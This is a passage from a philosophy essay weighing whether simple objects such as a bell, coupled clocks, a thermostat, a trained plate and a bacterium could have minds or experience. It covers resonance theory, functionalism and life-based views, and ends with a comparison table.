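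Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler point out in their 2019 resonance theory that everything vibrates, down to the smallest particles, and that nearby vibrating things often synchronize, as fireflies and Huygens's clocks do. They assume that all matter has some rudimentary experience. In their theory, parts that share a rhythm exchange information faster, and their small experiences may combine into a larger one. As evidence, Hunt and Schooler cite studies that connect brain rhythms with conscious perception.

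Those studies concern animals that we already have reason to think are conscious. They might show that shared rhythms help a brain to produce experience, but not that they would do so in a bell. If everything vibrates, vibration can't distinguish conscious things from others, so the theory has to explain the difference by shared rhythm alone. But a shared rhythm isn't enough, as seizures show. The theory lacks a case in which a shared rhythm predicts experience and we can check the prediction independently, which no one knows how to do for a bell.

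Hunt has also suggested a rule for how large a single conscious thing can be. Roughly, it can extend as far as a signal travels during one cycle of the shared rhythm:

x = v / f

At 40 cycles a second, signals that travel at 10 metres a second cover 25 centimetres per cycle, which is about right for a brain. But nerve fibres carry signals at about half a metre to 100 metres a second, so the rule allows sizes from about one centimetre to two and a half metres. Sound travels through bronze at roughly 3,500 metres a second, so a bell ringing at 440 cycles a second could be eight metres across and still count as one thing. The rule doesn't require any particular pace, since slowing both the signals and the rhythm by the same factor leaves x, the distance covered per cycle, unchanged.

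Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, also treat experience as fundamental, but they reach the opposite conclusion about bells. They compare inanimate objects to ripples on an ocean and living things to whirlpools that keep themselves going, and they hold that only living things are subjects of experience. They cite Levin's work on how living things define their own boundaries, though Levin's scale can include machines. The disagreement suggests that assuming experience is fundamental doesn't settle which objects have it, since Hunt and Schooler add resonance as a criterion and Bekkers and Ciaunica add life.

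### What functionalism says about the five objects

Functionalism implies that if a thermostat has beliefs because of its organisation, so does anything else with the same organisation, even if it is made of water pipes. On the order-only view, this includes a thermostat that takes a year over every transition. But functionalism alone doesn't settle how complicated a mind must be, so to judge a particular object we also need a theory of which organisation counts. Putnam suggested that being able to feel pain would probably involve preferences and an ability to learn. A bell's organisation is too simple for either, which is enough reason for a functionalist to exclude it.

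The verdicts in the table's first row are therefore functionalist, if Putnam was right about the role. The criteria of useful beliefs and goals fit functionalism well because they depend on what a system does, but a functionalist doesn't have to accept either. Adaptive inference could also be part of a functional role. Underived content adds a condition if it depends on a system's history, and self-maintenance adds one if it requires a living body. The possible experiences in the last two rows come from Chalmers's principle about information and from the assumption that all matter has some experience.

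| Criterion | Struck bell | Two coupled clocks | Thermostat | Trained plate | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and learning (Putnam, for pain) | No | No | No | No: the computer makes the adjustments | Doubtful |
| Useful to ascribe beliefs (McCarthy, Dennett) | No | No | Yes, but we hardly need to | Only together with its computer | Yes |
| Underived content (Adams and Aizawa) | No | No | No: its owner sets the standard | Disputed, even with its computer | Doubtful |
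| Coordination for self-maintenance (van Duijn and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pursuit of goals (Levin) | Almost none | Almost none | A little | A little, during training | More |
| Adaptive inference (Kirchhoff and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Yes, in their view, but doubtful |
| Experience from information (Chalmers) | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Experience from resonance (Hunt and Schooler) | Rudimentary | Rudimentary, perhaps combined | Rudimentary | Rudimentary | Probably more than rudimentary |
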